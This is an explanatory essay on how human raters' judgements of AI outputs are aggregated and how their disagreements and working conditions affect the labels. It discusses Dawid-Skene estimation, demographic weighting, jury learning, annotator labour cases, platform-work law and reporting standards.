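The best-known method for the first reading comes from medicine. Doctors who question the same patient may record different answers, and nobody has an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Applied to raters, the method runs in a loop:

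1. Guess the true label of every output, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each rater flags harmful outputs and how often she flags safe ones.
3. Use those rates, and the overall share of harmful outputs, to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The result can overrule a majority, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, show with a small example. In terms of harmful and safe outputs, suppose 20% of outputs are harmful and three raters have these records:

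| | Harmful outputs she flags | Safe outputs she flags | Her verdict here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

The method compares how well each possible label explains the three verdicts:

Harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

P(harmful) = 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) ≈ 0.11

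Two of the three raters said "harmful", yet the probability that the output is harmful is only 11%. This is partly because harmful outputs are rare. If half of all outputs were harmful, the probability would be 34%, which is still below half because the third rater is the most reliable.

The method gives no weight to a rater who flags 90% of outputs regardless of their content, because her verdicts carry no information about them. It corrects for a rater who is merely too strict, so her verdicts still contribute. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdworkers' judgements of what a word meant in a sentence, with up to 25 people judging each sentence. Most of the resulting labels had high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had shown low agreement, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as it would have with the conventional approach.

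The method assumes that if you already knew the true label, knowing one rater's answer wouldn't help you predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and describes the whole model as a simplification, but one that has proved very useful. The assumption is least plausible when raters share a background that affects what they notice.

### When the split follows a group line

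Suppose seven of the ten raters come from group A and three from group B, and the output contains a phrase aimed at group B:

| | Harmful | Safe | Share saying harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Group B | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All ten, counted equally | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Both groups, counted equally | | | 0.57 |

If one of seven raters in group A and all three in group B rate a phrase harmful, a majority vote labels it safe. Giving the two groups equal weight yields (1/7 + 3/3) / 2 ≈ 0.57, which makes the label harmful. The label changes once group B has more than about 42% of the total weight, so whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. The right weights depend on the raters' role. A developer estimating how the public would react should use each group's share of the public, while equal weights need some other justification, such as the fact that the phrase targets group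 B.

Equal weighting also magnifies mistakes in the smaller group. If one of the three raters in group B had clicked "safe" by accident, the weighted share would have dropped to 0.40 and the label would have flipped back. Recruiting more raters from group B would help more than giving extra weight to the existing three.

Dawid and Skene's method could treat group B worse than a majority vote does. If group A outvotes group B on many similar outputs, the method first labels those outputs safe and may then estimate that group B's raters flag too much. Suppose it estimates that raters in group A flag 80% of harmful outputs and 10% of safe ones, while raters in group B flag 90% and 60%. If half of all outputs are harmful, and six raters from group A call an output safe while four from group B call it harmful, the method gives a probability of about 99.9% that the output is safe. The probability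 is this high because the method counts group A's six votes as independent evidence and discounts group B's votes as oversensitivity.

A developer can't notice any of this without knowing who the raters are. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States, who reported their gender, age group and race or ethnicity. Each rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, on 16 safety criteria. After dropping 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

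When a panel is small, the label depends heavily on which raters are on it. If 40% of a large pool would call an output harmful, a random panel of three will label it harmful by majority vote about 35% of the time. With 104 ratings, researchers can draw many small panels from the data and see how often the label changes.

The demographic groups in the DICES dataset are small (13 raters were multiracial), and which group agrees most depends on the measure. By inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another most. By two simpler measures, including the share who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as rough stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly.

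### Choosing a jury

If the weights given to raters decide the label, a developer can at least choose them openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for doing this in *Jury Learning*. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people who also provided information about themselves. The system predicts how each rater would score a comment that none of them has seen.

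A developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, or three jurors from each of four racial groups. The system then draws 100 juries that match, averages the jurors' predicted scores within each one and reports the median jury's verdict. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, such as by including more women when the comments are about women, or ask for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict.

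To test it, the researchers asked moderators of online communities on Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The changes fell mostly on contested comments. Pairs of human raters had disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

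The 13.6% can't be attributed to jury membership alone, because the comparison also changed the prediction method. The new system predicted the average score of ten actual raters more accurately, with a typical error of 0.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with the classifier's 0.41, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with the original mix of raters. A changed verdict is also an improvement only if the moderators chose the jury well.

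Another of the paper's results is a reason not to treat groups as blocs. The standard classifier's predictions of individuals' scores were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individuals reduced it to 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement came from knowing the groups, so reserving a seat for "a conservative" or "a woman" determines fairly little about how that juror will vote.

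The jurors never read the new comment or talk to one another. They can't object to the votes the system predicts for them, and a developer could deliberately leave out a group that would dissent. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this last risk and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries.

### Is majority voting discriminatory?

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on AI, language technology and the social side of computing. They selected these from 30,897 papers by searching for keywords, screening titles and abstracts, and then reading the remaining papers in full. Three researchers then grouped the selected papers by theme.

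Of the 346 papers in the review, 252 (72.8%) focused on the global North and 35 (10.1%) on the global South. This is good evidence of a geographical imbalance in the research, at least at large English-language conferences. Of the same 346 papers, 99 (28.6%) mainly concerned subjective tasks, such as those involving toxicity, hate speech and safety.

Munir and colleagues' claims about disagreement are interpretations of the literature. They argue that majority voting silences minorities and that statistical methods rest on a "noisy sensor" fallacy, which treats differences of view as faulty readings. They list 21 papers to support the point about majority voting, but their tables don't show how many of the 346 papers used it, or how often it overrode a minority that was right. They also repeat the jury result as if jury membership alone had changed 14% of verdicts.

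Munir and colleagues' claim that high agreement requires removing dissenting raters or labels is too strong. The people who compared short answers with reference answers agreed almost perfectly, presumably because the task was clear. But the ten-rater example shows that the mechanism Munir and colleagues describe is real, and someone who saw only the final label "safe" would not know that every rater in group B had objected. The researchers don't reject statistics altogether, and one method they favour is a "soft" version of Dawid and Skene's that keeps a spread of probabilities over the labels.

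### Disagreement worth keeping

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) accept that not every minority view deserves preserving. They ask when disagreement helps people know more and give four reasons why it can.

Raters with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and are less likely to make the same mistakes. Some have learned to recognise harms that others overlook. Open disagreement pushes both sides to look for evidence and give reasons. Disagreement is also a reason for everyone to be less confident, so a dataset that records a 6–4 vote only as "safe" misleads the people who use it later.

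These benefits are greatest when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that comes from a particular social position, and they are small for routine tasks. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that experts disagree meaningfully even about clinical data, though many researchers assume that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. They also imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets and see nothing wrong, but whether the risk exists is a factual question, and she is right.

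The argument about recognising harms comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. According to this theory, what people can know depends partly on their social situation, and marginalised groups can develop concepts and habits of attention that others lack. For example, a Black woman in the United States may recognise the seemingly flattering phrase "strong Black woman" as a harmful stereotype. People achieve a standpoint by reflecting on a form of oppression and resisting it together with others, so group membership doesn't guarantee one, and outsiders can sometimes gain it.

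A developer therefore can't be sure of catching coded insults just by hiring more raters from group B. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. The developer then faces Goldman's problem of how a novice identifies an expert again, because if it can't see the harm, it can't easily tell who can. Even a well-chosen advocate may be a poor guide to how many members of the group would mind the phrase.

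Fazelpour and Fleisher also want raters to interact, because they think the benefits of disagreement don't come from adding up isolated judgements. This understates the value of isolated judgements, since a majority of independent raters can be more accurate than any one of them, and raters who see one another's answers before judging may anchor on them. A developer can get the benefits of both independence and interaction by collecting independent verdicts, letting raters exchange reasons, and then asking them to judge again.

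### The case for one answer from one person

Some disagreement comes from careless rating and should be disregarded. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters, 15% of their pool, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In-house experts judged more than 40% of the conversations benign, so a rater who called every one unsafe was very unlikely to be expressing a considered view. Checks for speed and identical labels are much safer filters than an agreement score because they don't penalise a rater for disagreeing with the majority.

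Unclear instructions also produce disagreement that isn't worth preserving. If half the raters think "harmful" covers swearing and half don't, they disagree about what the word means, and keeping the full spread of votes would preserve the developer's mistake in writing the instructions.

A product must also either show an output or withhold it, and the share of raters who object doesn't settle which. Suppose the output would hurt 40% of the people who see it and help the rest. Withholding it does less damage if hurting one person is more than 1.5 times as bad as depriving another of its help, so somebody has to compare those two harms.

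hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies put one expert in charge as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can take advice but has the final say on quality, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. A company that needs five experts to judge a single interaction may have made its product too broad. The guide allows that large organisations, or those working across several cultures, may need more people.

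This is sensible advice for a narrow product whose owner is entitled to set the standard. A single expert gives the team a consistent target and somebody to ask when a case is unclear. But her consistency isn't evidence that she is right. Passonneau and Carpenter note in a footnote that relying on one trustworthy annotator raises the question of how anyone determined that the annotator could be trusted. If she doesn't recognise an insult, the team has no other rating that could reveal the mistake. Having a second person, preferably one with a different background, judge a small sample independently would reveal some of what she misses with little extra work.

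### Telling error from difference

A developer can check directly for carelessness by having a rater judge some of the same outputs again, after enough time for her to forget her first answers. If she contradicts herself about as often as she contradicts other people, random slips could explain most of the disagreement. If she gives the same answers both times and still differs from the others, random slips are an unlikely explanation.

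The comparison can be put in numbers. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, two raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. Suppose each rater has a settled view of every comment but clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time at random. She would contradict herself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of repeats, and two raters with identical views would disagree just as often. To disagree 35.9% of the time, they would have to hold different views on about 28% of comments:

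0.72 × 0.18 + 0.28 × 0.82 ≈ 0.36

The 10% is invented, and repeat ratings would replace it with a measured figure. But a rater who misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it the same way next month, so her mistake will look like a stable difference of opinion. A rater may also change her answer because her standards have improved with experience.

Asking raters for their reasons helps with both problems. If the three raters in group B independently say that the phrase is a coded insult, other people can check how it is used. If they say they flagged the output because it contains a swear word, the instructions probably need rewriting. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest giving less weight to a judgement based on bad reasoning, and more to a conclusion that several people reach through different but sound reasoning.

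Asking raters to write down their reasons takes time, and it favours articulate raters over those who recognise an insult but struggle to explain it. A developer can limit these drawbacks by asking for reasons only on contested outputs. DICES used a quicker method: raters ticked specific kinds of harm, bias or misinformation, which gave at least a rough explanation for an "unsafe" verdict.

Adjudication can then deal with each cause separately. An adjudicator who finds a slip can correct the label. If she finds an ambiguous instruction, the developer should clarify it and have people rate all the affected outputs again, including those with unanimous ratings, since the raters may have shared the wrong reading. If a real difference of judgment remains, she should keep the original votes and let the developer apply whatever weighting it has chosen.

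The adjudicator can have blind spots too. If she comes from group A and has never come across the phrase, she may mistake three good observations for errors. Munir and colleagues recommend giving experts from the affected community the final veto over automated labels. A milder version would have someone from group B adjudicate alongside her whenever the votes split by group, and both would write down their reasons.

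## How do working conditions shape what raters say?

A rater who disagrees with the majority may have noticed something the others missed, but disagreeing can cost her money. Suppose she is 90% sure that an answer is wrong but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client's gold label is "correct". If she is paid $1 only when her judgement matches the gold label, she can expect to earn 30 cents by marking the answer wrong and 70 cents by marking it correct. Her own confidence matters only insofar as it helps her predict the label. Pay and quality checks of this kind give her a reason to report what she thinks the client wants instead of her own judgement.

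### Guessing the client's answer

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports how working conditions shaped what raters said at two companies that label images for AI developers. The researchers spent several weeks there in 2019. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the image or the label. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies and with staff at a Berlin firm that commissions labelled images.

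In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the team to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, and left the choice of categories to them. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several worried that they didn't know what the client expected. Nati, a quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

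On ordinary projects the team did not have to guess, because annotators took their questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to the team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being entirely sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along".

For a project in Sofia with more sensitive labels, the client instructed annotators by email to mark the sex, age group and ethnicity of every face in a set of photographs. The options for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no option for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from. Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer asked how he could tell whether a woman was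 over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear. Eva, the founder, said that when her team was unsure they asked the client, and "usually obey everything that they say".

Miceli and colleagues found that workers at both companies mostly took it for granted that the labels were self-evident and that managers and clients had epistemic authority. The higher a person's position, the more weight workers gave to that person's judgement. Workers did not necessarily resent this. Several said that clear instructions made the work easier, and tight deadlines made them rely on instructions even more.

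The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly because they expected power to be easier to trace there. Eva proposed the interviewees in Sofia, and several spoke too little English to say much. The study is therefore good evidence of how deference works in two image-labelling firms, but weaker evidence of how common it is among people who grade chatbots. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says more generally that annotators seldom have a channel for challenging the labels they apply, and that people assume whoever pays is entitled to decide what the labels mean. It cites the same fieldwork for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

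Under Coyne's extension model, a rater is right to ask what the client would want. A client building an app for car insurers can decide what counts as a severe scratch, and if Elisabeth's job was to apply her client's categories, the client's correction showed that she was wrong. But asking this causes trouble when the client is paying for evidence. A rater who guesses whether the client would consider an answer dangerous repeats the client's own assumptions. Her labels will fail where those assumptions are wrong, which is where the client most needed somebody else's opinion.

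### Who decides what counts as correct

Posada (2023) calls the wider pattern "epistemic authoritarianism" in *Platform Authority and Data Quality*. He argues that global platforms, which rely on exploited labour, especially in Africa and Latin America, impose their own conditions for what counts as "ground truth" when workers produce, label and verify data.

The term is too strong for some of what platforms do. An instruction to count ambulances as vans only sets a convention, and a buyer may specify what it is buying. But the same check that enforces a harmless convention can enforce a factual mistake. If the gold label for a medicine question is wrong, the platform's software marks down a pharmacist who answers correctly, just as it marks down a rater who forgot the ambulance rule.

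Miceli later led the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results. It treats them as authorities on data work, whereas academic studies usually treat them as people to interview. They are well placed for this role because a rater knows whether she had time to read the whole answer and whether she was guessing at the client's view. This doesn't make her an authority on every subject she labels, but a developer can hardly judge the quality of her labels without knowing these things.

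### Is this epistemic injustice?

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term for wrongs that people suffer as knowers, and describes two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes someone less than she deserves because of prejudice against people like her. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks a concept that someone needs to understand or explain her own experience, because people like her have had little part in shaping its shared concepts. Her best-known example of this is women who faced harassment from men at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

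Elisabeth's experience doesn't clearly fit either kind. The client overruled her because of its position as the client, and would presumably have overruled anyone else in her job.

The face-labelling project comes closer to testimonial injustice. Anna, an intern assessing the Sofia company's social impact, thought that the ethical problems with such labels might be "too complicated to explain to refugees", and mentioned the workers' apparent lack of curiosity. If staff never asked the annotators about racial categories because they assumed refugees would have nothing to add, that would be testimonial injustice, since Fricker includes cases in which prejudice stops anyone from asking. But Anna also said that staff lacked the vocabulary themselves, and the language barrier troubled the researchers too. That barrier could be overcome, since Ali translated the instructions into Arabic on another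 project. The interviews can't establish whether prejudice, language or cost was the main reason.

The annotators surely had a concept for people from their own region, but the client's form had no box for that ethnicity. The omission is a serious fault in the form rather than a hermeneutical injustice, which would involve a gap in people's understanding.

Whether Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice applies depends on why the developer disbelieved the rater. If three raters from one group flag a coded insult that everyone else misses, a developer that discards their labels because it always follows the majority has made a mistake, but not necessarily out of prejudice. A developer that discards them because it thinks people from that group are touchy has done the raters a testimonial injustice. The final dataset would look the same in both cases. The concept therefore explains less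 of this industry than the industry's critics might hope. For example, a wage of $1.70 an hour may well be unjust, but it does not by itself wrong someone as a knower.

### Experts with little say

Companies hire professional raters for what they know, and these raters can earn more than $75 an hour, but that doesn't always give them more control. bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI lab through a broker. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and Victoria's paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined. She said that the scoring criteria kept changing and that team leaders, some of whom had put "No DMs!" on their profiles, rarely answered questions. Her colleagues worried openly that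 one badly rated task could end their contracts.

A time limit can cancel out the benefit of hiring an expert if raters who exceed it aren't paid. Suppose an answer takes 15 minutes to skim and 30 minutes to check properly, and the limit is 20 minutes. An expert would earn her full fee for skimming the answer but nothing for checking it properly, even if she found the error that the developer hired her to find.

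Victoria was paid far better than the annotators in Buenos Aires, but the annotators had a steady salary and someone to ask when they had questions. A second worker, whom bianet calls Deniz, accepted lower rates from the Russian company Yandex and had good relations with his team leaders for two years. Then his whole team of 30 learned by email that the project was over. Both accounts are anonymous, and two people are too few to show what is typical.

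Credentials don't guarantee high pay either. taz's *Ausbeutung im Tech-Sektor* describes John, a doctoral student in literature from Brighton who wrote prompts and rated the answers for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He earned about €14.30 an hour, slightly above the British minimum wage at the time. Over three months he worked 36 paid hours and spent another 12 on unpaid training, which lowered his average to about €10.70 an hour. Some of that training was for projects that never started.

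Some experts help set the criteria, as Katya did on her Mercor project. Writing criteria gives a rater much more authority than applying someone else's, but Katya had to write hers without knowing what they were for.

### Complaints, lawsuits and layoffs

Much of the public record from 2025 and 2026 consists of allegations. Several lawsuits claim that companies misclassified workers, treating them as independent contractors while controlling their work as an employer would. A contractor usually has no right to sick pay or a minimum wage and can lose her work without notice, so she has more to fear than an employee does from a poor rating of her own work.

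The Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* covers a May 2025 suit alleging that Surge AI made annotators do unpaid training and docked their pay when they missed nearly impossible time limits. Surge did not respond to the newspaper. An earlier suit against Scale AI alleged that workers who questioned their pay on the company's Slack channels soon lost access to those channels. If true, this is the clearest case in these lawsuits of a company punishing workers for speaking up, although they were complaining about pay, not labels.

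bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, unpaid waiting time and invasive monitoring. A settlement usually leaves open whether the claims were true. The suits have continued, and Morse (2026) reported another in July, in which the plaintiffs accuse an AI-training company of misclassifying thousands of students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods.

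On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with European regulators, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. In the complaints, which CNA (2026) describes, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's freelancers as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also says that four workers asked for copies of their data and received no answer. Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, a spokesperson said that only certain projects record screen activity and that workers opt in and switch the tool on themselves.

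DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, had studied the platform separately and found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. One of its researchers, citing interviews with workers, said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows 7 minutes and 12 seconds per task for someone who never stops, or 4 minutes and 48 seconds for someone who sleeps for eight hours. That may be enough for some tasks, but on any that need longer, the bonus rewards the rater for not reading closely. These are researchers' findings, which carry more weight than a complaint but less than a regulator's decision.

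In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) reports that the outsourcing company Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta gave notice that it was ending its work there. The reasons are less certain. In February, a Swedish newspaper had revealed that Meta's camera glasses captured intimate recordings. A worker Arends calls Grace said that staff had heard the contract ended because of that story, and that someone had gone looking for the people who leaked it. "They were like, if we find you, we are going to deal with you," she said. Grace earned about $230 a month before tax, and Meta's software logged her productivity and bathroom breaks. Neither company responded to Arends, so Grace's account is the only evidence of the threat. The threat concerned a leak to the press, but a worker who has heard it may well hesitate to tell her manager that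 an instruction is wrong.

### Does the pressure change the labels?

None of this evidence measures how many labels would have been different under better conditions. Elisabeth's account comes closest in the fieldwork, because she says she changed her reading after the client corrected her. But this is one person's memory, and the client may have been right.

Experiments provide some evidence about the effects of time and pay. Wen and colleagues' readers approved many wrong answers, but they all had three minutes per passage, so the result doesn't show how much better they would have done with an hour. In a 2009 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk sorted traffic-camera photographs and solved word puzzles for different rates of pay. Those who earned more did more tasks but were no more accurate, so a developer shouldn't expect higher pay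 alone to improve judgements. But the experiment varied how much people earned, and a rater's incentive to copy the client's view comes from what she has to do to get paid.

It is plausible that working conditions distort labels, and fieldwork offers decent support for this, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably varies a lot by task. A developer could measure it on its own projects by giving two comparable groups of raters the same outputs. It would pay one group for every completed judgement and the other only for judgements that match the gold labels, and show both groups their results as they go. If the developer deliberately makes some of the gold labels wrong, it can count how many raters in each group learn to repeat the mistakes.

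### Refusing and appealing

The simplest way to protect honest raters is to let them skip prompts they can't judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating Google's Gemini models could no longer skip prompts far outside their expertise. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

A generalist who can't judge the medical content of an answer about a child's medicine would score its clarity and tone instead. Even if she says so in a note, her score goes into the data as a judgement of the whole answer unless somebody reads the note. Paying raters the usual rate for a "can't judge" response would prevent this. Some raters would use that option to avoid hard work, but a developer can check a sample of the skipped items, and unjustified skips are easier to detect than false scores.

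Raters also need a way to appeal a rejection. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of model answers. The worker had earned $20 to $30 when they received an email suspending them for allegedly breaking the platform's policy. They asked for an explanation but got no proper response and no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch without answering its specific questions.

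The chain of reviewers in Buenos Aires worked better because workers could send questions through it all the way to the client. But it let them ask what the client meant, which is different from arguing that the client was wrong. Appealing a gold label is also of little use if the person who wrote the label decides the appeal.

### What the law adds

Two new sets of rules give platform workers some rights of this kind. The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the rules apply to work done in the EU through a digital platform, including online work, wherever the company is based. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* on 12 June 2026. It passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according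 to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The US and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the UK and Indian governments abstained.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Presumes employment where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise | Requires correct classification but imposes no particular status |
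| Automated decisions | Information about the systems, human review of significant decisions and a right to contest them | Information about the systems, a written explanation of significant decisions, and review of withheld pay or a suspended account |
| Position in December 2026 | Four of 27 member states met the deadline | Binds only countries that ratify it, from 12 months after the second ratification at the earliest |

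EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed three that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania met the deadline too. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but in the meantime raters in most of the EU generally can't enforce the directive against a platform. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that, for contracts that already existed on 2 December, the presumption of employment doesn't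 apply to work done before that date.

The ILO convention on platform work guarantees the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship. It asks governments to consider extending the guarantee to other workers, who include many raters. Some summaries overstate this protection, including the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), which says that it applies whatever a worker's employment status.

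The rights that matter most for dissent also apply only in narrow circumstances. The convention's right to a review covers decisions that an automated system generates. If software suspends a rater because her agreement score fell too low, she could ask for an explanation and a review. If a human reviewer rejects her work, she would have to rely on a more general clause about settling disputes. Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. That might protect a rater who has to view very disturbing material, but it won't help a generalist who doesn't know enough to grade a medical answer. Neither set of rules entitles a rater to have her label stand, but they can reduce the risk of giving an unpopular label by making it harder for a platform to withhold her pay or drop her without explanation.

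The directive doesn't apply in Nairobi. The convention could apply there if Kenya ratifies it, but it covers platforms that use automated decision-making systems to organise work. An outsourcing company with its own offices and employees may not count as such a platform.

Workers can also organise. The convention commits ratifying countries to promote freedom of association and collective bargaining for platform workers, and the directive bars platforms from using personal data to predict who will join a union. Smart and colleagues note that crowdworkers typically have little chance to unionise, though Kenya has a Data Labelers' Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that she would face fewer problems if she worked for Meta directly. An association could tell a client that a rubric mislabels a common phrase without revealing which rater noticed. But the association has much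 less bargaining power when the client can end the contract, as Meta did with Sama.

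## What should be recorded about a rater's judgement?

A rater who appeals a rejection has a better chance if the platform kept her original answer, her reason and the instructions she was following. Researchers need the same details to decide how far to trust her label. Even published papers, which are supposed to explain their methods, often leave these details out.

### What papers leave out

Of two audits from 2026, the one by Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered more years and more kinds of rating. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". Gemini-3.1-Pro then found 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers and extracted details about each in 26 categories. Mei and colleagues looked only at papers that evaluated long machine-written texts. An LLM extracted details from most of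 their collection of over 1,800 papers, but the figures below come from 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that people read in full. The readers checked each paper against 20 criteria and gave credit for any information, however vague.

| Detail reported | Rating tasks, 2018–2025 | Papers on long texts, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90% | 35% (platform) |
| Number of outputs or items judged | 86% | 85% |
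| Number of raters | | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 34% (released) | About 50% |
| Inter-rater agreement | | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | | About 30% |
| Pay | | 29% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24% | |
| Raters' training | 19% | |

The audits seem to disagree about recruitment because they checked for different things. For example, a paper that reports only that its raters were crowdworkers describes its recruitment but doesn't name the platform.

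In the second audit, 23% of papers didn't say how many raters took part, and 15% didn't say how many outputs the raters judged. Reported sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040. Suppose a paper reports that raters preferred its new model in 60% of comparisons. If the two models were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur 38% of the time with 10 comparisons, but almost never with 1,000.

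More than half of the papers met seven or fewer of the 20 criteria, and none met them all. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet 15 or 16.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues allow for this by scoring each task only on the details that apply to it:

score = details reported / details that apply

The score is the share of applicable details that a paper reports, so a paper that gives 8 of 16 scores 0.5. A paper whose task had one rater loses nothing for omitting inter-rater agreement. For subjective tasks, five facts about the raters' backgrounds also count. Every detail has the same weight, so a paper can make up for leaving out its instructions by stating how many outputs it used.

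Tasks that evaluated models scored consistently lower than tasks that created datasets. Papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks for evaluation tasks, even though a paper's main claim may rest on the evaluation. Some researchers may have trained their raters well without reporting it, but a reader can't tell whether they did.

### What existing forms cover

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for filling these gaps. Two of the best known are datasheets for datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and data statements, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) recommends adapting a form of this kind and publishing each rater's answers alongside the combined label. The same group then designed *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a form specifically for crowdsourced labels.

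*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), by Shimorina and Belz, covers one experiment at a time. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of the datasheet's questions, including what raters see, how freely they can choose their pace and whether they can give feedback. Researchers can answer most of these before the study begins. If they publish their answers beforehand, readers can see whether they later changed the number of outputs or the quality checks.

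Miceli and colleagues have argued for documenting the whole process that produces the data, including the power relations within it.

| Form | What it describes | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and data statements | A dataset | Where the data came from and, broadly, who labelled it |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Crowdsourced labelling, from instructions to release | Whose views the developer wanted, what it paid and how it turned answers into labels |
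| Human Evaluation Datasheet | One experiment | What raters saw and how researchers checked and processed their answers |
| Miceli and colleagues' proposal | The people and companies behind the data | Who set the categories and who could question them |

For the face-labelling project in Sofia, a datasheet could list the seven ethnicity labels. A record of the kind Miceli and colleagues want would add that the client chose the labels and that the annotators raised no questions, although their own region was missing from the list.

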